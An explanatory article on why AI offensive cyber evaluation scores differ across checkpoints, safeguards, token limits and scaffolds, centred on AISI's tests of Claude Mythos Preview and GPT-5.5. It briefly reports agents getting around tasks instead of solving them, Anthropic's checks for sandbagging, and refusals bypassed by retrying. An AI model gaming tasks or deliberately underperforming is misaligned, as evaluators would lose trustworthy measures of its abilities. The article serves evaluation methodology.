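# Model snapshots, versions and reasoning-effort settings in comparisons of AI cyber evaluations

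## What a cyber evaluation score describes

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. The models are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Testers give them a command line, standard hacking tools and a target, which is roughly what a human attacker would have. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent evaluations like these as tests of whether a model can use tools over many turns, responding to the results, to solve problems such as finding a security vulnerability.

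The public usually sees cyber evaluation results as a percentage beside a model's name, and readers compare these percentages across reports. Such comparisons are often misleading because one name can cover several versions of a model, and the same version can score very differently depending on how the tester ran it.

### Tasks and ranges

The simplest kind of test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained security exercise that people also play competitively. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the setup as a vulnerable server with a string of text, the flag, hidden on it. The model has to exploit the vulnerability and return the string. A computer grades each attempt by checking whether the strings match, so it can mark thousands of attempts without human judgement. The drawback is that the mark is all or nothing, so a model that gets nine-tenths of the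 way scores zero, as does one that never finds the server.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable of their day), keeps a private suite of such exercises, which it calls narrow cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a full suite of 96 tasks and uses a subset of 70 for comparisons with older models. The subset has four difficulty levels: 18 tasks are at "technical non-expert" level, which someone with a technical background but little security experience can typically solve; 25 are for apprentices, with roughly one to three years in the field; 19 are for practitioners, with three to ten years; and 8 are for experts, with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes)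 per attempt. The score is the average success rate. Because there are only eight expert tasks, going from always failing one to always solving it raises the expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

AISI also records how long each task takes a human. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that these times come from timing experts on over a third of the tasks and from experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes about 12 hours.

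A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must chain many steps to reach a goal. Ghanem pointed out that a typical capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge has at most a handful of machines, all of which can reach each other. A range has walled-off sections, so the model has to explore, backtrack, and use what it learns in one part of the network in another.

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network. According to McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, it must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes reconnaissance, credential theft, reverse engineering and movement from machine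 to machine. The usual score is the number of steps completed, averaged over several attempts (often ten) of up to 100 million tokens each.

Testers can also count only the attempts that reach the end, which gives quite a different score. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed three of ten attempts (30%) and an average of 22 of 32 steps (69%) across the same ten attempts.

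The Last Ones is easier than a well-defended company network. It has no active defenders or defensive tooling, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. It is also no longer AISI's hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder one, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the only goal there is to recover the password hash of a particular administrator account.

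### The layers of a configuration

A configuration is everything that determines what the tester measured: the checkpoint, the safeguards, the reasoning setting, the token limit, the scaffold and the number of attempts. Changing any of these can change the score, even if the model's name stays the same.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. A checkpoint (or snapshot) is one saved state of those weights, and several can exist under the same public model name. For instance, AISI received two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one did better on AISI's cyber tests. The released version, which customers or partners receive, is a checkpoint together with its safeguards and serving setup. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation run before release, often on a checkpoint that is not the final one.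 AISI ran such a test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, using a version that predated the launch, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from helping attackers, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, automatic classifiers, and monitoring of users. A test with safeguards off measures what the model can do, while a test with them on comes closer to measuring what an ordinary customer could get out of it. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy and warns that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Even weak safeguards can affect a score. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again.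 If they had counted each refusal as a failure, they would have reported a lower score for the same weights.

The next two layers, the reasoning setting and the token limit, involve three terms that are easy to confuse. Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. Reasoning effort is a named setting that changes how much of this a model does. A thinking budget is a numerical cap on the reasoning tokens it may use in one call, where a call is a single request to the model. A token limit covers the whole attempt, which on a hard task can run to hundreds of calls, and it counts input and output as well as reasoning. In their tests outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues set all three separately:

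| Term | Form | Applies to | Value in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Named level (low, medium, high, xhigh) | How much the model reasons before acting | xhigh for Anthropic's models, high for OpenAI's |
| Thinking budget | Number of reasoning tokens | One call | 16,000 |
| Token limit | Number of tokens of all kinds | One attempt at a task | 5 to 30 million, depending on the benchmark |

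The token limit is so much larger partly because the model typically has to reread the record of its work at each call. Forty calls with an average of 50,000 tokens of history use 2 million input tokens, not counting any reasoning. A tester can therefore raise the token limit twentyfold without letting the model think longer at a given step, or raise reasoning effort and leave the token limit unchanged.

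Limits matter because success rates on cyber tasks tend to keep rising as the limit goes up. They also come in different units. In a joint study, AISI capped attempts at 50 million tokens while the security company Irregular capped them at 1,000 turns, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Turns vary in length, so there is no fixed conversion between the two.

The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. AISI mostly uses a simple one, in which the model reasons, issues a command, reads the output and repeats. When the record of an attempt grows too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold can replace the older parts with a summary. It may also include rules about answers. In the cyber data that McFadyen and colleagues reused, the models received feedback on whether they had completed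 the task, which is more generous than giving no feedback. More elaborate scaffolds can improve the same model's performance, and AISI says that results from its simple scaffold and 2.5-million-token limit understate what models can do. It accepts this to keep results comparable over time.

The last factor is the number of attempts at each task. More attempts make an average success rate more precise without pushing it up or down, but they do push up the score if the tester reports the share of tasks solved at least once. When a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 0.3, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%, while the average success rate over those attempts would be around 30%.

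The score also depends on how the total token budget is split between the number of attempts and their length. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the models tested could finish The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore produce no completions, while one attempt of 100 million tokens, the same total, might succeed.

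These layers can vary even within one chart. AISI's first Mythos Preview report charts step counts for The Last Ones, where some models have ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Others have fifteen attempts up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that. AISI states this in the caption, so readers can allow for it.

### Real and apparent disagreement

Suppose two testers run the same model on the same 100 CTF tasks, with the same checkpoint, safeguards, reasoning setting and scaffold, and one attempt per task. The model can solve 30 of the tasks within 2 million tokens. It needs between 2 and 20 million to solve another 30, and it cannot solve the remaining 40. The first tester sets a token limit of 2 million and reports 30%. The second sets a limit of 20 million and reports 60%. Both scores are correct, and either tester could reproduce the other's by changing only the token limit.

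This disagreement is only apparent, because the results come from different configurations under one name. A disagreement is real when the configuration was the same and the results differ by more than chance can explain. Chance can explain a larger gap than one might expect. If a model had a 30% probability of solving each of 100 tasks and made one independent attempt at each, its score would fall between about 21% and 39% in about 95% of repeat runs. Chance alone could therefore explain scores of 30% and 36%. If both testers in the example had used the 2-million limit and still reported 30% and 60%, something would have gone wrong in one of the tests.

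Two testers' scores could differ because only one of them screens for cheating. CAISI and other evaluators have found that agents can use their tools to get around a task instead of solving it.

Another is a fault in the test environment. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to work towards, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to correct this in future versions. If a later model fails the corrected range, that will not contradict the earlier result, because the test will have changed. The same caution applies to AISI's narrow tasks, where published scores cover 70 tasks in one report and 71 in another. A fair comparison needs the same test as well as the same configuration.

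Readers often cannot tell which kind of disagreement they are looking at, because one of the reports leaves out a layer. AISI notes that some organisations now state their token, turn, cost and time limits, but not yet consistently. Apparent disagreements can also come from carry-over, which means applying a result measured on one version to a later version without repeating the test. A score that was correct for its original checkpoint can then seem to conflict with a new measurement of different weights.

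### Who publishes cyber results

Developers test their own models and publish the results when they release the models, and they also use outside suppliers. One supplier is Irregular, which builds private cyber evaluations and lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that use its suite (*The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*). Irregular's terms differ slightly from AISI's. *Introducing SOLVE+* uses "atomic task" for a focused task on a single problem, much like a CTF, and "scenario" for a chain of such tasks that forms a full operation, like a range.

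Government institutes form another group. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI. When it published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it had been working with CAISI for more than a year to test its models' cyber capabilities. The institutes sometimes publish together, as in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which includes results on ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether it can build a working exploit.

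Academic groups tend to publish the test along with the scores. *Cybench* (2024) collected professional-level CTFs and divided each into subtasks to allow partial credit, which ordinary CTFs don't give. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) is a similar collection for ranges, with 8 simulated company networks containing 156 internal machines, plus 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications.

Publishers differ in which configurations they can test. A developer can run any checkpoint it has saved, with safeguards on or off. An institute or a contracted tester can test only what the developer provides, often for a short time. Ghanem mentions short windows of pre-deployment access as one reason AISI turned to automated tests early on. Academics without special access have to use the released version, unless the weights are public.

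Common standards for reporting these details are at an early stage. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft guide until March 2026, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Guidance for agents is less developed. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on evaluation, excludes agent tests because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffold design and the setup of the test environment. Outsiders also cannot readily run the CTFs that AISI and OpenAI use because, as *Cybench* pointed out, they are not open-source. Readers of scores from those suites have to rely on whatever description of the configuration the publisher gives.

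## How checkpoints with the same model name come to differ

When outside testers receive a pre-release checkpoint, their report uses the final product's name, although the developer may have changed the weights again before release. The developer can also change the safeguards around the weights, before or after release. Some of these changes raise a cyber score and others lower it.

### Further training

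In the simplest case, training continued after the testers received their copy. More training usually makes a model better at cyber tasks, so testing an early checkpoint tends to underestimate the released version's ability. Consistent with this, the newer of the two Claude Mythos Preview checkpoints that AISI tested did better.

A model doesn't improve evenly at everything during training, though. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described its tests of several checkpoints (a system card is a developer's description of a model and its test results). Some checkpoints did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic observed the same with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A later checkpoint can therefore be worse at cyber tasks than an earlier one,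 perhaps because the last part of training improved something else.

Anthropic investigates drops in scores between checkpoints because they could mean that a model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of one check. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from two partly trained checkpoints, the final checkpoint, and a "helpful-only" checkpoint, which lacked the training to refuse harmful requests. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the transcripts for refusals and deliberate errors, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. They also manually reviewed cases where scores had fallen a lot between checkpoints.

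### Faults in early copies: the o1 test

An early checkpoint can also score badly because it has trouble operating the scaffold. The best-documented example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) jointly tested in late 2024, before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) stated that their copy had problems calling tools and formatting its output, and that it lacked the full set of safeguards planned for the public version.

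These problems matter because the model had to write each command in a prescribed format so that the scaffold could extract and run it. If the format was wrong, the model could lose a step even if its idea was good. US AISI allowed only 100 messages per attempt, with one tool call in each.

The testers first ran the evaluations on a development set, tasks used to find and fix problems, and read the results by hand. They adjusted the prompts and test environments and then ran the full evaluations. Some faults remained, so they returned to the development set, made more fixes and ran everything again. The fixes included simple mechanisms that helped the model recover from errors. The published scores therefore come from an early checkpoint in a scaffold that the testers had adapted to it.

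US AISI gave the o1 checkpoint ten attempts at each of the 40 CTFs in Cybench. It solved 45% of the tasks at least once, compared with 35% for the best reference model. Its average success rate was 34.5%, compared with 29.8%. UK AISI used 47 tasks, 32 of them private, and got the opposite ranking. On tasks at technical non-expert level, o1 solved 79% at least once in ten attempts, while the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. On apprentice tasks, the figures were 36% and 46%.

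One summary in the technical report instead gives o1 46% on the apprentice tasks, the same as Claude, probably by mistake. The report's results section and US AISI and UK AISI's web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both give 36%. The breakdown by skill also fits the lower figure, with 36% for finding vulnerabilities and 38% for exploiting them.

Chance could explain either ranking. On Cybench, o1 solved 18 tasks, including all 14 that the October Claude solved. If the two models were equally able, four tasks that only one of them solved would all go to the same model one time in eight. o1 was the only model to solve three of the tasks, all in cryptography, but it solved one of these only once in ten attempts. UK AISI described the differences it found as within the margin of error.

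The two known defects of the test copy could have affected its scores in opposite ways. Any tool-calling faults that survived the fixes would have lowered its scores, and the institutes thought that a version better optimised for tool use might do better on many of the tests. The missing safeguards could have raised the scores by making the model less likely to refuse. The institutes did not estimate the size of either effect and made no claims about other versions of o1. US AISI noticed that o1 kept solving new tasks late in its 100 messages, after the other models had levelled off. This hints that the faults could have lowered its scores considerably, because a model that makes good use of late messages loses more when it wastes some.

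### Refusals added late

Developers may strengthen a model's refusals shortly before release, which lowers the released version's score relative to an earlier copy in any test that leaves safeguards on. Suppose a model can solve a share *s* of the tasks and refuses a share *r*, with solvable and unsolvable tasks refused equally often. Its score is then *s* × (1 − *r*). If two checkpoints can each solve 60% of the tasks, one that refuses 2% of all tasks would score about 59%, and one that refuses 30% would score 42%.

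Testers can recover some of the loss from refusals by retrying, as AISI did with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model has an independent 30% chance of refusing each attempt, it will refuse five times in a row only about 0.2% of the time. But retrying doesn't help when the model always refuses a particular task.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes late changes of this kind. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, the first model it rated as having critical cyber capability, while it strengthened protections, including by training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's charted exploit-development scores for Astra reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders, not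 the default production configuration. An ordinary customer who repeated those tests correctly might therefore get much lower scores.

Safeguards can also hide an improvement. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Claude Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber evaluations when it ran without safeguards, but only comparable when it ran with them.

Refusals sometimes exclude a model from a comparison altogether. Google DeepMind (2026) tested how well models find vulnerabilities in changes to Chrome's code, and left out competitors' versions newer than Claude Opus 4.6 because they refused the tasks. Readers of Google DeepMind's chart could easily conclude that Google's model was ahead of all its current rivals, although the newer ones have no scores.

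### Variants with fewer restrictions

Some developers offer security professionals a separate variant that refuses less. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose flagship. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), ordinary customers get Sol with system-level safeguards, which are separate from the model and screen requests. Approved defenders in Daybreak Blue get Sol without this screening, and those in a stricter tier, Daybreak Red, get GPT-5.6-Cyber.

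OpenAI measured how often each configuration completed requests for advanced cyber work, such as developing a chain of exploits. Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes the outside screening. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Since removing the screening made almost no difference, Sol's own training was enough to produce nearly all the refusals.

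A reader who mistook these completion rates for a measure of skill would think that GPT-5.6-Cyber was around fifty times as capable as Sol. OpenAI's skill tests look very different:

| Test | What the model has to do | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Internal zero-day test | Find unknown vulnerabilities and judge their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
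| Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing | Find vulnerabilities and document them well | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitBench, limit of 300 turns | Build a full exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine | GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber lost the report-writing test because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, the gap narrowed when OpenAI raised the limit to 600 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol are evidently much closer in skill than in willingness to help. A refusal rate also applies only to the requests used to measure it. Sol could not have come first on ExploitBench if it had refused 98% of the tasks there.

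However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of refusals on scores. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at certain cyber tasks as well as to refuse less, and the page does not separate the two effects. The models also differed in how much they reasoned. OpenAI ran each at its highest publicly available reasoning level, where GPT-5.6-Cyber tended to use more tokens.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* called GPT-5.6-Cyber "a more cyber-permissive version" of Sol but didn't mention its additional training. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* stated that the model outperformed OpenAI's other models at all tasks, which OpenAI's own results contradict.

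Google has a similar variant, 3.5 Flash Cyber, which did significantly better than both the standard 3.5 Flash and the newer 3.6 Flash on Google DeepMind's Big Sleep evaluation. Its score would therefore overstate what either of those models can do.

One set of weights can also have two model names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks certain cyber and biology tasks, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser restrictions. If the two got different cyber scores in otherwise identical tests, the cause would be the safeguards or chance.

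### Aliases and changes in service

Software developers' programs send requests to a model through an interface called an API, naming the model they want. Some names refer to a fixed checkpoint, while others are aliases that the provider can later point to a different checkpoint. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* documentation lists the alias "daybreak-red-latest", which pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026. OpenAI recommends fixed snapshots to customers who want consistent performance and behaviour.

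A tester who uses an alias can unknowingly test two different models with the same script. The score could rise or fall, depending on whether the new checkpoint is more skilled or refuses more. For example, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's completion test, and an alias that moved from it to GPT-5.6-Cyber would raise the result by almost 38 percentage points. If the alias switched halfway through a test, the average would not match either model's score.

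Consumer products change in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from 6 August, covers an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, stayed on the July version, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes. Two people could therefore use "GPT-5.6 Sol" on the same day and get different models. OpenAI disclosed this and labelled the versions by month.

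The two cards allow a comparison of the July and August versions. OpenAI also measured several versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model that it updated in May and June 2026. The June and October 2024 releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet can be compared because US AISI and UK AISI used both as reference models in the o1 test.

| Model name | Test | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
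| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cybench, average success rate | 26.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's CTF tasks | 96.7% | 97.06% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber refusal test, production data | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber refusal test, synthetic data | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Compliance with the policy on gore | 0.604 | 0.827 |

None of the differences in cyber skill is large. The two Claude versions are 3.6 percentage points apart on Cybench, where each score has a standard error of 6 to 7 points. In tasks solved at least once, they differ by one out of 40. The two CTF scores for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by less than one task out of 63. Both scores are so close to 100% that the test could hardly have shown an improvement.

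Another limitation of the August CTF score is that it does not come from the version OpenAI released. OpenAI ran its cyber tests on what it called "near-final, representative checkpoints", and justified this by saying it had added no new training designed to advance cyber capabilities between those checkpoints and the final models. That is a reason to expect similar scores, although other training could still have had some effect.

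The change in GPT-5.5 Instant is much larger. It shows how much a model's tendency to produce certain content can change within months under one name, though the content in this case is unrelated to cybersecurity. Such updates also affect published comparisons, because OpenAI takes its figures for older models from their recent versions. OpenAI warns that these figures may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

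Even if the weights stay fixed, the provider can change how it serves them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's output as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer. It planned to make Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, so two customers could get different scores from the same checkpoint. It also planned a monitor that can interrupt Astra when the model appears to be doing something unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops, and an automated cyber test would probably record that as a failure.

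Measurements of such changes are scarcer. One is the rise from 1.5% to 2.0% for Sol through Daybreak Blue, where only the system-level safeguards differed. Anthropic made another when it tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, which adds safety instructions to each conversation. These instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests. On a cyber test, such instructions would be more likely to lower a score than raise it.

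### Reporting the highest of several checkpoints

A developer that has tested several checkpoints must choose which scores to publish. For the Claude 4 models in May 2025, Anthropic gave its decision-makers every score that any checkpoint had achieved, but published results from the final models unless it stated otherwise. It generally followed the same rule for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but wrote that many of its dangerous-capability evaluations "measure whichever snapshot scored highest". By September, its stated default for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was the final snapshot.

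OpenAI's August card gives cyber results for one representative checkpoint of each model, whereas its July card reports something close to a maximum, but for biology. The nonprofit SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and OpenAI published the scores of the strongest configurations.

Anthropic calls its use of all the scores conservative, which is true for a safety decision because underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. However, the highest score is biased upwards as an estimate of what the released version can do, because the top-scoring checkpoint probably benefited from luck.

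Suppose that four checkpoints are equally able, with a true success rate of 50%, and that a test measures each with an independent standard error of 7 percentage points. This is roughly the error from 50 tasks with one attempt each, if the model has an even chance on every task. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected highest score is

true rate + *c* × standard error,

where *c* depends on the number of checkpoints. It is 0.56 for two checkpoints, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With four, the highest score will on average be 1.03 × 7 ≈ 7 points too high, or about 57%. The chance that it lies above the true rate at all is 1 − (1/2)^4, or 94%. An outside tester who ran the released version once would expect to get 50%, and readers might wrongly infer that the model had got worse or that one of the tests was faulty.

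The calculation applies only to errors that vary independently from one checkpoint's run to the next. Published standard errors, such as US AISI's 7.1 points for o1 on Cybench, often also include uncertainty about how the model would do on a different selection of tasks. If four checkpoints attempt the same 40 tasks, an unusually easy selection helps them all equally, so the relevant error is how much each score would change if the testers repeated the same tasks. In the o1 test, the score would have changed little, because o1 solved most tasks either in all ten attempts or in none. Its results on the individual tasks imply a run-to-run error of about 0.7 points, so choosing the best of four such checkpoints would add less than a point. The bias is greater when testers make only one attempt per task and there are many tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

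Real checkpoints are rarely equally capable, so the one with the highest score may be better than the others, but the developer may release a different one. If the developer reports the highest score on each test, it may publish a set of scores that no single checkpoint achieved, since one checkpoint may lead in biology and another in cybersecurity. To avoid reporting a score inflated by luck, the developer can choose the best checkpoint on a first run, test it again, and publish only the second score.

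## Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview and the comparison with GPT-5.5

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest public example of two checkpoints with the same name getting different cyber scores. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to partners in a programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme, in which about 50 organisations use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in important software. AISI published results for one checkpoint in April, then for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April and for a newer Mythos checkpoint on 13 May. The press compared GPT-5.5 with the older Mythos checkpoint.

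### AISI's two reports

In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level CTFs 73% of the time.

It could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the IT part of the network.

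AISI did not say in that post which checkpoint it had tested. In May, it wrote that it had since received a newer one with stronger cyber results. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI did not explain how the two checkpoints differed or say whether it had run them at the same reasoning effort.

### Which checkpoint partners received

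The stronger checkpoint probably existed on launch day, although Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities" within a month.

The main evidence is Anthropic's system card for the model, which says that external testers assessed "an early snapshot" for cybersecurity, whereas the card's own results came from the final snapshot unless otherwise stated. The card does not name the testers, but their findings match AISI's. In both accounts, the model was the first to finish a private range simulating an attack on a corporate network, and it failed on a second range with industrial equipment. The only mismatch is that the card puts the first range at over 10 hours of expert work, while AISI's estimate is 20.

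*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, calls the two checkpoints "early" and "April" and states that Glasswing partners received the April one on 7 April. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* also reported that partners received the newer checkpoint. AISI's May post does not specify which checkpoint the partners had.

If Epoch is right, partners were already using the stronger checkpoint when AISI published its first results. Those results were correct for the checkpoint that AISI had, but probably understated what the released version could do. Anthropic warned in the system card that the external results were a lower bound because the model might do better with a higher token limit, but it did not mention that a later checkpoint might also do better.

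Anthropic's Glasswing update of 22 May cites AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both ranges. This is accurate for the newer checkpoint, but the update doesn't mention the older one. It therefore appears to contradict AISI's April post, which reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, and neither document explains the difference.

### How the comparison with GPT-5.5 moved

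After AISI's results of 30 April, the two models looked about equal. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and both averaged around 22 steps. On expert-level CTFs, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, at 71.4% against 68.6%, which was within the margin of error. (One minor site, in Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, printed the two range counts the wrong way round.)

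Some journalists drew policy conclusions from the comparison. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) called GPT-5.5 "nearly as good" as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, and Axios wrote that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might not have needed to restrict Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 was already on general sale.

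The press was comparing an early version of Mythos Preview with something close to the finished GPT-5.5. AISI said in its May post that its earlier reporting used the older Mythos checkpoint. For GPT-5.5, AISI had what OpenAI's system card called "a representative launch checkpoint", along with one that refused fewer cyber requests.

In May, AISI put the newer Mythos checkpoint at 6 of 10 on The Last Ones and GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10. The published figures for both models are as follows:

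| Source | The Last Ones, Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | Expert CTFs, Mythos Preview | Expert CTFs, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, April | 3 of 10 | – | 73% | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 system card | – | 1 of 10 | – | 66.7% |
| The Decoder, on AISI's results of 30 April | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| AISI, 13 May | 6 of 10 (newer checkpoint) | 3 of 10 | – | – |

Epoch AI looked for the same shift across about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which it combined into a single index. The April version of Mythos Preview was around 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was around 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5. Epoch thinks people who called the models equal were not necessarily wrong, since they were talking about the early version.

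The index includes AISI's ranges among its inputs, so it does not independently confirm AISI's result. The two Mythos versions also took partly different tests. For example, the early version has a score on Microsoft's CTI-REALM, a test of defensive skills, while the April version has one on ExploitBench. The gap between the versions therefore depends partly on how well the index puts different tests on one scale.

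Epoch also argues that many of the benchmarks first used to compare the models were too close to their maximum to reveal a gap. For example, AISI's six longest tasks would each take an expert over eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under the same limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

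But this can't explain every close result. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 29.2%. Both scores were far below the maximum, and Epoch confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable. Mythos Preview's lead is much larger on AISI's ranges and on tests of exploit development than on CyScenarioBench, which is the benchmark most similar to a range.

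Cost can also change the comparison. AISI gives each model the same number of tokens, but token prices differ between models. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview detected vulnerabilities more accurately than GPT-5.5, but concluded that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

### Figures that changed without an explanation

The table contains three smaller discrepancies. Mythos Preview's expert CTF score fell from 73% to 68.6% in April. GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.7% in OpenAI's system card to 71.4%. Its completions of The Last Ones rose from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10, and then to 3 in 10. AISI gave no reason in its May post for the last of these changes, and The Decoder gave none for the others.

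The changes in the CTF scores are small. The percentages in the system card and The Decoder's article all fit a set of 105 attempts, five at each of 21 expert tasks. If that is the set, Mythos Preview fell from 77 successes (73%) to 72 (68.6%), while GPT-5.5 rose from 70 to 75. That put GPT-5.5 ahead, whereas OpenAI's card had placed it second.

The newer Mythos checkpoint can't be the reason for the fall to 68.6% if AISI's statement about its earlier reporting is right. AISI may have repeated some attempts, corrected the grading or changed the list of tasks. The older GPT-5.4 scores 52.4% in both places, which suggests that the tasks and grading stayed the same for GPT-5.5. New attempts or a different GPT-5.5 checkpoint are therefore more likely explanations for the change in its score. If AISI did run new attempts, chance could easily account for a difference of five. OpenAI's card gives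 a margin of ±15.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5's score, although that probably includes uncertainty about the choice of tasks.

Chance could also explain the differences in range completions if the counts come from three separate sets of ten attempts. One model could easily complete the range once in one set and three times in another. But the sets may overlap, so adding them up to get 6 completions in 30 attempts could count some attempts twice.

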